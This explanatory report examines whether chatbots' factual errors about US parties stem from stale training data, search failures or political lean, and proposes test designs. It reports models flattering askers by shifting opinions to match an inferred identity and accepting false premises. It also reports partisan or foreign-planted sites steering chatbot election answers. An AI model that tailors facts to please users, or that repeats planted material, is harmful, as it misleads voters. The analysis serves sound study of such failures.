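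Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, measured this decline in newer models with 200 multiple-choice questions about financial and economic news for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. They fitted each model's accuracy over time as a high plateau, followed by a straight decline and then a low plateau. Claude Haiku 5.5 began to decline in October 2025 and reached its low plateau in June 2026, Anthropic's declared cutoff for the model. The timing varied by subject, with accuracy reaching its low level in March 2026 for questions about market movements and in August for economic policy and public affairs.

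Haiku 5.5's decline happened entirely under a Republican administration. A tester who treated everything before June 2026 as known would put eight months of news that the model only half knew, much of it about Republicans, into the "before the cutoff" group. The model would then appear to have a higher error rate on Republicans, even for events it had supposedly learned about.

### Comparing parties within narrow date bands

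Testers can control for outdated knowledge by comparing the parties only on events from the same short period, with search switched off so that the model has to rely on its training. In the worked example, the gap between the parties then disappears, because the error rate is 40% for both after the cutoff and 5% for both before it. This works if the model's knowledge is roughly constant within each period and each period contains enough events for both parties.

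Wide bands break the first condition. *TiEBe*'s last period, from 2023 to April 2025, includes both the change of administration and the declared cutoff of every tested model. Suppose such a band contained 50 events for each party, and 40 of the Republican events but only 10 of the Democratic ones came after the cutoff. The model from the worked example would be wrong about 33% of the Republican events and 12% of the Democratic ones, a larger gap than in the full set. Monthly bands would be much safer, especially around the measured cutoff.

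The second condition is harder to meet because the opposition generates less news. With 160 Republican and 40 Democratic events after the cutoff, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 points. Even unlimited Republican events would reduce it only to about 15, so the tester should look for more Democratic events. State politics can supply them, but a governor's scandal usually gets less coverage than a president's, so the tester should compare a Democratic governor's scandal with a Republican governor's.

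No published study appears to have used this control to compare error rates by party, although suitable data exist. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* collected PolitiFact claims from 2007 to October 2024, recorded each claim's date and speaker, and tested models on half of the claims from each year. A researcher could label each claim by the party it helps and compare the models' errors month by month. Because the data stop before the change of administration, they would show more about party differences in familiar news than about false denials of new events.

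### Plotting error against distance from the cutoff

Instead of sorting events into bands, a tester can plot the error rate against the number of months between each event and the model's measured cutoff, with a separate curve for each party. If outdated knowledge explains everything, the curves will coincide, even though more of the governing party's events lie to the right of the cutoff. A gap between the curves at the same distance would need another explanation. A simple statistical version is:

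log-odds of an error = f(months from the cutoff) + b × party

Here f is a flexible curve that the tester estimates from the data, and b is the remaining difference between the parties. The tester assumes that knowledge fades in the same way for both parties' news. The tester can also combine results from several AI models with different cutoffs, so that the same event might fall six months before one model's cutoff and six months after another's.

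Researchers have examined how models' accuracy varies with the date of a claim, but not to separate the effect of outdated knowledge from that of party. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) analyzes whether a model's training cutoff affects its accuracy on fact-checked claims. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often did better on claims from after their cutoffs than on earlier ones, so errors don't always become more common after the cutoff.

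A possible reason is that most fact-checked claims are false. Of the 214,646 claims that Guo and colleagues analysed, fact-checkers had rated 76.3% false and 4.3% true. A model with no information about recent events would score well on such a set by labelling every claim false, but it would also deny every real event. A study of false denials should therefore plot the curve using only true events and plot false claims separately.

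Questions whose old answers are still correct can also distort the curve. Qian and colleagues found that repeating the previous month's value would correctly answer 47% of their numerical questions, so they left those out of their main accuracy measure. Similarly, a model with outdated knowledge names the right president until a new one takes office. Questions about who holds office would therefore cause a sudden rise in errors about the party that has just won, and testers should analyse them separately.

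### Asking models with different cutoffs about the same event

A tester can ask an older and a newer model about the same events instead of comparing events from different dates, which always differ in other ways too. This staggered-cutoff design uses events that happened after the older model's cutoff and well before the newer model's. The table uses invented figures to show how often the two models might falsely deny closely matched Republican and Democratic events from that period.

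| Explanation | Older model, Republican events | Older model, Democratic events | Newer model, Republican events | Newer model, Democratic events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated knowledge only | 40% | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Slant that appears only without information | 50% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Slant that remains after training on the events | 50% | 30% | 20% | 5% |

If the newer model answers correctly, a language model can learn and accept that the event happened. But the middle row shows that the older model may be slanted even if the newer one shows no slant, because a slant may affect only events that a model has no record of.

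The design assumes that the models differ only in training cutoff. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which are compared in *TiEBe*, come fairly close to meeting this condition. GPT-4.1, which had more recent training data, led by 14 percentage points on all events but by only 2 points on events before 2023. Almeida and colleagues conclude that most of its advantage came from more recent knowledge. The small difference on older events supports this, though the models could still differ in how readily they decline questions.

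Li and colleagues used older models to check whether their questions had become harder over time. Four Qwen2.5 models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and their accuracy fell less than that of the five newer models. A separate test of company earnings shows why this check is needed. Claude Haiku 5.5 recalled 40.3% of earnings figures from before its decline and 29.7% from after it. An older Qwen model's accuracy fell by almost as much on the same questions, leaving a drop of only 0.7 points specific to Haiku. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 46.7 points of a 56-point drop remained.

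Researchers have compared models with different training cutoffs on general news and finance. Using this method to compare errors about matched Republican and Democratic events is still only a proposal.

### Reversing the party in power

Testing an era when the other party governed is a more direct way to separate recency from party. The proposal is to ask open-weight models with cutoffs before January 2021 about the early Biden administration. Anyone can download these models and run them unchanged. Most of the news they lack would concern Democrats. If outdated knowledge were the only cause, the error rates in the worked example would reverse, to 30.5% for Democrats and 12.8% for Republicans. A constant slant against Republicans would raise their error rate in both eras.

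If the effect of recency is the same size in both eras, two equations separate it from the slant:

gap under Republicans = slant + recency

gap under Democrats = slant − recency

Each gap is the Republican error rate minus the Democratic one. If the gaps were +22 and −12 points, the slant would be half their sum, 5 points, and the recency effect would be half their difference, 17 points. This calculation works only if the two eras are similar, so the tester should count each party's events in both. For example, Trump stayed in the news after leaving office, and the GDELT Project recorded a sharp peak in coverage when a New York jury convicted him in May 2024.

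The main obstacle is the quality of the old models. Qian and colleagues tested three families of small models whose developers had deliberately limited the training text to fixed dates. Two of the families included versions with text ending in 2020. Versions from the same family differ mainly in their cutoffs, which in principle makes them ideal for this test. But the 2020 versions got only 28% of financial facts from before their cutoffs right and 27% of those from after, about the same as guessing. Testers can't measure the effect of outdated knowledge with a model that does this badly even on facts from before its cutoff. The models might do better on major news, but testers would have to confirm that first.

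Nobody appears to have published the reversal test for false denials. A more practical version could use a capable model with a 2023 cutoff, because Democrats held the White House until January 2025. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a candidate because its measured knowledge ends in September 2023 and it declined only 32% of questions about later events. A tester could compare the model's errors about both parties in 2024 with its errors about both in 2025, after the governing party changed. Congress was divided in 2024, so the reversal would be less complete than in early 2021. OpenAI also declares a cutoff of July 2024, so the model may know some of that year's events. The tester would need to check its knowledge month by month before treating the two years as equally unfamiliar.

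## Are search and sourcing failures politically neutral?

Search can correct a model's outdated knowledge, but only if the system runs the search and uses the right pages. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC News reports over two weeks in February 2026. On the questions about the United States and Canada, switching search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points. With search on, the chatbots still gave 1,497 wrong answers across all regions. In 71.5% of those cases, the system had found no useful page or had relied on a page that gave different details.

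The study compared languages and regions, not political parties. Researchers have good evidence that chatbots draw on politically uneven sources, but they have not shown that search failures cause more false answers about one party than about the other.

### What the logs would show

A system's logs can record whether it searched, what query it wrote, which pages the search returned and which it cited. The table shows how neutral and partisan failures would differ at each stage.

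| Stage | Neutral failure | Partisan failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The system skips the search for recent news about either party, and for sport. | It searches for one party's news but not for an equally worded question about the other's. |
| Wording the query | The query drops a name or date for both parties' events. | The query adds a word such as "hoax" for one party's events only. |
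| Finding pages | The search returns nothing useful on thinly covered events, whichever party they concern. | Equally well-covered events produce useful pages for one party only. |
| Choosing among pages | The system relies on an outdated page because it ranks first. | Given equally good pages, the system repeatedly passes over those that help one party. |
| Reading them | The model confuses people or dates equally often for both parties. | The model misreports or sets aside clear evidence mainly when it helps one party. |
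| Answering | The answer leaves out a caveat for both parties. | From equally clear pages, the model states one party's news as fact and calls the other's unconfirmed. |

Every partisan failure in the table is a difference between matched questions, so a single log can't reveal one.

The definition of B holds the retrieved evidence fixed, so it leaves out any bias in how the system gathers that evidence. Take a chatbot that has no record of recent events. It searches for 90% of questions about party A's news and 60% of questions about party B's. When it searches, it finds a suitable page 90% of the time and reads that page correctly 95% of the time, whichever party is involved. Its accuracy will be:

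party A: 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 77%

party B: 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 51%

A tester who looked only at answers that followed a search would find 85.5% accuracy for both parties and miss the problem. Testers therefore need to compare how often the model searches for each party, as well as how often it makes errors.

Users normally see only the citations, which are an incomplete record of the sources a chatbot used. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on fuller logs from 613 people who donated their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. Some claims in the answers came from pages that the search had returned but the chatbot had not cited.

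### Why chatbots that can search often don't

After the Maduro denials, the Tow Center offered an explanation in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026). Chatbots don't search the web for every question because live search uses a lot of computing power and makes users wait. According to the article, automated routing systems decide when to search, using signals from the question and its context, and can wrongly treat the training data as enough. Companies don't disclose how the routing works, and it probably changes constantly.

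Perplexity said its system answered a question about Maduro wrongly because it had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that such a flag can make a system spend less computing power on a question and answer from old information. This kind of filter could be politically neutral. But real reports of assassinations and invasions resemble hoaxes, so a filter trained mostly on hoaxes about one party might also obstruct searches for real news about that party. Outsiders can't check this without access to the routing system or a large set of matched questions.

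*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested when AI models search, using 200 general-knowledge questions and 200 questions about facts from news of 17 and 18 November 2025, which was probably too recent for the models' training data. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and 1% of the general-knowledge questions. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions, but answered 38 of those 39 correctly.

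The wording of a question seemed to affect how well models searched and answered. Pathirage and Srijomkwan took the share of news questions on which a model searched and answered correctly, then subtracted the share on which it neither searched nor gave a sound answer from memory. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions containing a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest", and 0.57 to 0.58 on the rest. The two groups contained different questions, so the time words may not explain the whole drop. Still, if a tester asks about one party's "latest scandal" and the other party's "scandal", a difference in the answers may come from the wording rather than the party.

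Products also differ in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models, GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Companies' standing instructions account for some of this variation. OpenAI's o4-mini ran searches on 634 prompts under its own instructions but only 478 under those of GPT-5.3-chat. If ChatGPT denies an event that Claude confirms, the reason may be that Claude searches more.

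Searching doesn't always improve a model's answers. An AI judge rated the factuality of each model's answers to the prompts on which that model had chosen to search. GPT-5.3-chat's answers scored 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 without, while Claude's scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without.

Neither study compared search rates for news about different parties. Pathirage and Srijomkwan's questions covered only technology, health, business and entertainment.

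### Wrong one day and right the next

Full Fact has built a benchmark that can detect changes in a chatbot's answers over time. For ten weeks, its team asked leading AI models the same questions every day. Staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Those questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

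Many of the answers were accurate, but a chatbot can get a question wrong one day and right the next, as the title of the first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, indicates. Models sometimes presented old information as current, and in a handful of cases gave clearly inconsistent answers.

The answer may have been corrected because the system ran a search it had skipped the day before or found better pages, or because the company changed the system's instructions. As with the Maduro answers, retraining is unlikely to explain such a quick correction. A fixed political slant in the model wouldn't explain it either.

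The change may also be chance. If a chatbot randomly gets a question wrong 30% of the time, it has a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% chance of being wrong one day and right the next. Asking once a day for ten weeks would then produce about 14 overnight corrections even if nothing had changed in the system. Asking ten times a day would help, because a switch from ten wrong answers to ten right ones is very unlikely to be chance.

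Rapid correction doesn't rule out political bias, since a company might fix errors faster when one side complains. A tester could test for this by measuring how long after an event a chatbot starts answering reliably, using matched stories about each party. If one party's stories regularly took longer, the tester would need to check whether clear reports of those events also came out later.

### From the question to the right page

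To search, a system has to turn the question into a query. Nearly 80% of the prompts that Amani and colleagues studied contained more than 20 words, while almost all the queries had fewer than 15. The systems also took new query words from earlier in the conversation and from previous search results. A user's political remarks could therefore influence a later query about a plain fact.

A slanted query doesn't necessarily produce results with the same slant. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) found that right-leaning queries returned more left-leaning sources, perhaps because search engines try to offset the slant. The effect was similar on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. A tester has to save both the query and the results to find where a skew arose.

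A false assumption in the question can also survive a search. When Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in questions about real news, the accuracy of four leading models fell from 88–96% to 19–70%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The researchers think the models looked for material that fit the user's account instead of checking it. A critic who builds an accusation into a question may therefore get an answer that supports it, whichever party they accuse.

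The models rarely misread the right page once they had it. Three AI judges sorted the errors from the main test by cause, and the largest groups were:

- no relevant material found, 38.8%
- a relevant page with different details, 32.7%
- a badly formatted answer, 9.2%
- evidence found but overridden by the model's own reasoning or beliefs, 8.2%
- a fact attributed to the wrong person, organisation or place, 4.5%
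- the right page misread, 3.3%.

These shares are approximate because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors. Cases where a model overrode its evidence are the most relevant to claims of political slant. They made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with less than 10% for each of the other models. But even these errors may come from a general tendency to treat surprising news as suspect, which Gemini 3 has also done with lists of software.

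### Political fact-checking with the right evidence

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and three colleagues tested how much evidence helps models match PolitiFact's six ratings for political claims, which range from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They ran each model first without added evidence, though some versions could search the web, and then with summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built.

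They scored the models by macro F1. For each rating, precision is the share of the model's uses that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, and a perfect score is 1. The table covers the models that the researchers tested both with and without search, using six summaries per claim.

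| Model | No search | Search | Summaries only | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Search nearly tripled GPT-4o's score but slightly lowered those of the Gemini models, which almost never cited a source. The search version of GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, so much of its improvement may have come from finding PolitiFact's own verdict. GPT-4o mini did worse with search and summaries together than with summaries alone. The extra pages may have distracted it, but OpenAI's search version is a separate model and may differ in other ways.

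The scores with summaries overstate how well the models weigh evidence, because a model could do well by finding the matching summary and copying its rating. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the six supplied included the matching one for 98% of the claims. The scores are also a poor guide to current chatbots, since all the models date from 2024 or early 2025. Comparing scores with and without summaries is more useful, because the same models went from failing to doing well when they received the matching summary.

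The published results don't break down the errors by party. GPT-4o's rise from 0.26 to 0.76 could come from similar gains on claims that favour each party, or from a large gain for one and a small gain for the other.

### Blocked and licensed outlets

AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers. A website can ask particular crawlers to stay away through its robots.txt file, but compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked these files for 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 58.0% of neutral outlets asked GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, to stay away, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones.

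Whether OpenAI loses access to more of the left than of the right depends on how one measures a site's lean. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also classified about 15,200 websites by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. Sites with strongly Democratic audiences (7.3%) and strongly Republican ones (7.0%) blocked GPTBot at about the same rate, but sites with mixed audiences blocked it more often (18.5%). By both measures, OpenAI seems to lose access mainly to the political centre.

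*Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. If the misinformation that crawlers can still reach mostly favours one party, blocking could tilt a chatbot's errors towards that party without anyone intending it.

Most of these figures concern training rather than live search. OpenAI has separate crawlers for its search index and for fetching pages at a user's request, and fewer outlets block the latter. To find out what a live search can't reach, a tester has to check the rules for the search crawlers.

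Licensing deals can create further differences between chatbots. The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Washington Post and Le Monde are among the newspapers that allow OpenAI's crawlers but block those of other AI companies. The New York Post is a conservative paper, so a competitor without such a deal might have less access to conservative reporting for purely commercial reasons.

Losing access to one outlet doesn't always cause errors, however. In Suzgun and colleagues' test, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did, perhaps because the companies respond differently to the BBC's restrictions. Claude still answered 90.4% of the questions correctly, because other outlets carried the same facts.

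### The lean of the sources that chatbots cite

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that most news citations went to centrist outlets, and that left-leaning outlets were cited far more often than right-leaning ones. OpenAI's models gave 14.5% of their news citations to left-leaning outlets and 0.3% to right-leaning ones. The shares were 26.3% and 0.8% for Google's models, and 23.6% and 1.2% for Perplexity's.

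Crawler blocking probably doesn't explain the shortage of right-leaning sources, because neither of Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's measures shows right-leaning sites blocking GPTBot more often than left-leaning ones. Search systems may rank outlets by popularity or reliability, and their rankings may also be politically biased. DeVerna and colleagues found that the sources cited by OpenAI's search models also leaned left, even after the researchers removed PolitiFact from the analysis. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center.

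A chatbot that cites one side's outlets more often doesn't necessarily make more errors in that side's favor. For example, a left-leaning newspaper's report that someone has shot a Republican is enough for the chatbot to confirm the shooting. The lean of the sources matters more when only one side's outlets cover a story, or when outlets omit facts that embarrass their own side. A test of whether this lean causes false answers should therefore concentrate on such stories, with equal numbers about each party.

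### Partisan sites posing as local news

In an audit published in Politico on 25 September 2026, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested how chatbots use partisan sites that look like local newspapers. It gave seven chatbots election prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. The share ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

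Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, a ratio of about three to one. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period. If they had produced three times as many relevant articles, a system with no political preference could have cited them three times as often. To tell whether chatbots favoured left-leaning sites more than their higher output would explain, we would need to know how many relevant articles each side published.

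NewsGuard built the prompts around sites it had already chosen, so the 48.2% figure doesn't estimate how often voters encounter these sites. The audit also measured citations rather than false answers. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That interest is a reason for someone else to repeat the audit, but it doesn't justify dismissing the counts.

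Other investigations have found that this weakness has benefited both parties. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, describes ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. When NPR asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the "Kalamazoo Beacon". All 16 of the Beacon's stories were about McCann. It is unclear who runs the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign committee denied involvement.

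On the other side, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) relays a Washington Post investigation of the Ballot Brief, a website designed to influence chatbots' election answers. In the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from nonprofit groups, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

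Planted material can also lead to plainly false answers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes a Russia-linked fake video that accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a Senate seat in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims. According to Huo, Google's products avoided promoting the pro-Democratic sites that ChatGPT cited. Google's filters may handle websites and videos differently, but someone who judged the company's politics from these two cases would conclude that its tools were biased against Democrats.

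### Testing with search off, search on and the article supplied

A tester can isolate search failures by asking the same question under three conditions: with search off, with search on, and with search off but a correct article in the prompt. If the model is wrong when it searches and right when it has the article, the system failed to find or select the evidence. If the model is still wrong when it has the article, the error needs another explanation, such as misreading or a slant in the model.

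The article should state the fact plainly, without a fact-checker's verdict. For matched events, both articles should come from the same news agency and be similar in length and tone. Search results change quickly, so the tester should run both questions in a pair at about the same time and save the pages returned.

Here are invented results for 100 matched pairs of recent events.

| Condition | Wrong about Republican events | Wrong about Democratic events |
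|---|---|---|
| Search off | 60 | 60 |
| Search on | 30 | 15 |
| Article supplied | 4 | 4 |

The model's accuracy is similar for both parties' events when it has no sources, and again when it is given the article. With search on, it makes 15 more errors about Republican events than about Democratic ones. If the four errors it makes when given the article also occurred with search on, the system failed to find or select evidence for 26 Republican events and 11 Democratic ones.

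If the logs show that no search ran for 18 of the 26 errors about Republican events and 3 of the 11 about Democratic events, the decision whether to search accounts for the whole gap, because 8 errors remain on each side. The tester could then force the system to search, or add the same date to every question. If adding the date closed the gap, a difference in wording would be the likely cause. If the system still searched less often for Republican events when the wording, dates and coverage matched, the failure would be partisan even though the model read both parties' news equally well.

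Suzgun and colleagues ran the test with search on and off. DeVerna and colleagues also supplied evidence, but it included the verdict. Neither study compared matched events involving the two parties.

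## Does a model's political lean cause its factual errors?

Sometimes a chatbot gets a fact wrong even with a correct article in its prompt. An old training cutoff or a skipped search can't explain such an error, which makes political lean a more plausible cause. *Directional Hallucinations* (Wang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) studied errors of this kind and found that the material models invented leaned left more often than right. This is the most direct published evidence that a lean affects what models get wrong. But it depends on an automatic classifier that may not work on single sentences, and nobody has yet shown that changing a chatbot's lean changes which facts it gets wrong.

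### Invented sentences in answers about the news

The researchers used 21,727 American political news articles from 2012 to 2022, with 10,261 from left-leaning sources, 4,252 from centrist sources and 7,214 from right-leaning sources. Llama 3 8B wrote one neutral question about each article. Llama, Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and GPT-4o mini then answered each question, with instructions to use only the article.

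A program called ANAH-v2 compared each sentence of the answers with the article. The researchers counted a sentence as a hallucination if the article contradicted it or didn't support it. A second program, the classifier, then labelled the hallucinated sentences left or right.

| Model | Hallucinated sentences, left-leaning articles | Centrist articles | Right-leaning articles | Hallucinations labelled left, left- and right-leaning articles | Hallucinations labelled left, right-leaning articles only |
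|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 22.5% | 19.7% | 20.7% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 15.1% | 12.4% | 14.0% | 67.0% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 64.2% | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.9% | 7.7% | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% |

The models hallucinated at similar rates whatever the source's lean. Three of the four did slightly worse on left-leaning articles, the opposite of what we would expect if a left lean made models less accurate about conservative reporting. The direction of the errors was more striking. Across the four models, the classifier labelled 63.2% of hallucinations about right-leaning articles as left.

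The classifier's known mistakes don't explain this figure. Wang and colleagues had trained it to tell left-leaning articles from right-leaning ones. On 1,446 articles that it hadn't seen, it recognised 77% of the left-leaning ones and 70% of the right-leaning ones. If it were equally accurate on hallucinated sentences, the share it labelled left would be:

0.77p + 0.30(1 − p)

Here p is the share that really lean left. If the result were 63.2%, p would be about 71%, so correcting for the mistakes would make the leftward tilt larger.

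But a sentence gives a classifier much less text to work with than an article does, and many hallucinated sentences may have no lean. For example, one article in the set, from the right-leaning Washington Examiner, reports criticism of President Biden over the detention of the basketball player Brittney Griner in Russia. If a model added that Griner had won two Olympic gold medals, the sentence would count as a hallucination even though it is true, and the classifier would have to label it left or right. If half of the hallucinated sentences were neutral and the rest split evenly between left and right, the classifier would produce the 63.2% by labeling 73% of the neutral sentences left.

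The results give some reason to doubt the labels. The published figures imply that the classifier called about 70% of hallucinations left-leaning when the article leaned left, and 63% when it leaned right. The gap is seven points, compared with 47 points on whole articles. Either the hallucinations had little to do with the article's lean, or the classifier could barely tell left from right in a single sentence.

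Running the classifier on the accurate sentences in the same answers would help settle this, but the published checks cover only whole articles. If the classifier also labeled 63% of the accurate sentences about right-leaning articles as left-leaning, the apparent tilt would come from the scoring.

The choice of articles is a less likely explanation. The larger number of left-leaning articles raises the overall share of left labels, but it can't affect the share among right-leaning articles. Topics could matter more, because hallucinations were most common in articles on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and gun control. If left-leaning outlets wrote more about healthcare, the classifier might have learned to treat the subject as a sign of left-leaning text. Comparing accurate and hallucinated sentences on the same topic would test for this too.

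The researchers also tested a possible mechanism, that models fall back on a political lean when they are unsure. If they do, their hallucinations should lean further left as their uncertainty rises. The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy, which is higher when a model gives many possible next words a similar probability. Average entropy was 0.64 in hallucinated sentences and 0.32 in accurate ones, so the models did hallucinate more when they were unsure. Within the hallucinations, each extra unit of entropy multiplied the odds of being labeled left by 2.32 for DeepSeek and 1.47 for Llama. For Mistral the estimate was 0.71, a decrease in the odds that could be due to chance.

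Even if the labels are right, the study doesn't show that a political lean caused the hallucinations. The researchers didn't change any model's lean or compare the models' opinions with their errors. The same training text could have given a model left-leaning opinions and, separately, left-leaning phrases that it uses to fill gaps in its knowledge.

### Measuring knowledge before testing for bias

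A model may correct more false claims about one party because it knows more about that party, or because it is more likely to reject any claim about that party. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) separated these explanations by first measuring what the model knew. They used the positions that German parties had declared on 38 policy claims before the 2024 European election.

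For each position, they asked GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B two direct questions. For example, they asked whether it was true that the far-right AfD favoured permanent border controls within the EU, and also whether it was true that the AfD did not. They asked each question three times, which gave every model a knowledge score from zero to six for each position.

They then asked loaded questions that took a false claim for granted, such as whether voters resented the fact that the AfD did not favour border controls. Annotators judged whether each answer accepted the false claim, rejected it or was unclear. The table shows GPT-4o's results.

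| Party | Accepted the false claim | Rejected it | Rejected it all three times when knowledge was weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left party | 40.9% | 39.9% | 0% |
| SPD (centre-left) | 51.1% | 26.0% | 0% |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 50.9% | 26.1% | 8% |
| AfD (far right) | 22.5% | 60.5% | 25% |

GPT-4o's knowledge of party positions partly explains why it rejected false claims about the AfD so often. It was never consistently wrong about the positions of the AfD or the CDU/CSU, but it was consistently wrong about some positions of the SPD and the Left party. Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o rejected false claims about the CDU/CSU and the SPD equally often.

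The last column covers positions on which GPT-4o had answered only two or three of the six direct questions correctly. If the parties differed only in how well GPT-4o knew their positions, the rates in this column should be similar. When GPT-4o had answered all six correctly, it rejected the false claim every time for 57% of the loaded questions about the AfD and 52% of those about the Left party. Its greater tendency to reject claims about the AfD therefore appears mainly where its knowledge was weak.

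The published percentages imply that the weak-knowledge result for the AfD rests on only 24 loaded questions about four policy positions. The annotators also counted "I don't know" as a rejection, so some of the difference may be because GPT-4o said "I don't know" more often about the AfD.

A low knowledge score can reflect a tendency to answer yes rather than a lack of knowledge. GPT-4o answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6% when it was no. A model that answered yes to every question would score three out of six regardless of its knowledge.

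A false claim's plausibility may also affect whether a model rejects it. The companion study of false assumptions about German politics found that a GPT model rejected unlikely scenarios more often than likely ones, and false claims about a party with extreme positions may sound less likely. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may challenge controversial parties more often, as people do. Its relatively high rejection rate for false claims about the Left party fits this suggestion. The other two models didn't share GPT-4o's pattern. Llama rejected false claims about the Left party most often, and Mistral rejected only 9% to 13% of false claims about any party.

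All the claims in the loaded questions were false, so rejecting them was correct. GPT-4o made fewer errors on these questions about the AfD than about any other party. The researchers say that the rejections seem to confirm the widely discussed left-wing bias of chatbots, although they leave other explanations open. If a left-wing lean caused this pattern, it made GPT-4o more accurate about a far-right party's positions. The same readiness to reject claims would do harm if it extended to true claims about the AfD. The researchers collected answers to loaded questions based on true claims but didn't analyse them, so nobody yet knows whether it does.

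A political lean might cause errors through motivated reasoning, in which people judge information more harshly when they dislike its conclusion. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four political experiments from psychology using models with no assigned personality, and found that the models didn't show the human pattern. This counts against the idea that models deny unwelcome news as partisans sometimes do, although a lean could still affect their answers in some other way.

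### What opinion questionnaires measure

Much of the evidence that chatbots lean left comes from asking them for opinions. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested how far those opinions depend on who seems to be asking. The study collected 30,990 responses from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test and two sets of questions by the polling organisation Pew Research Center.

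For most of the Pew questions, the researchers had Democrats' and Republicans' answers, so they could calculate which party each model's answers were closer to. On the 500 questions that divided the parties most, the models were closer to Democrats 70% to 77% of the time when the prompt didn't mention who was asking. When the researchers added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14% and 43%, and all six models moved closer to Republicans overall. The share rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

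An audit that uses one prompt can therefore give a misleading picture of a model that many kinds of people use. Its score combines the model's usual tendency with the effect of who is asking. The choice of questions affects the score too. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 right-wing statements and 20 left-wing ones in the Political Compass Test, so a model that tended to agree with everything would appear to lean right.

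Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that a prompt that doesn't identify the asker isn't neutral. When they asked the models which answer an unidentified asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time, close to the 87% for a self-described progressive. The models usually described the unidentified asker as a researcher, pollster or academic. On this view, part of the measured left lean comes from the models tailoring their answers to an imagined academic.

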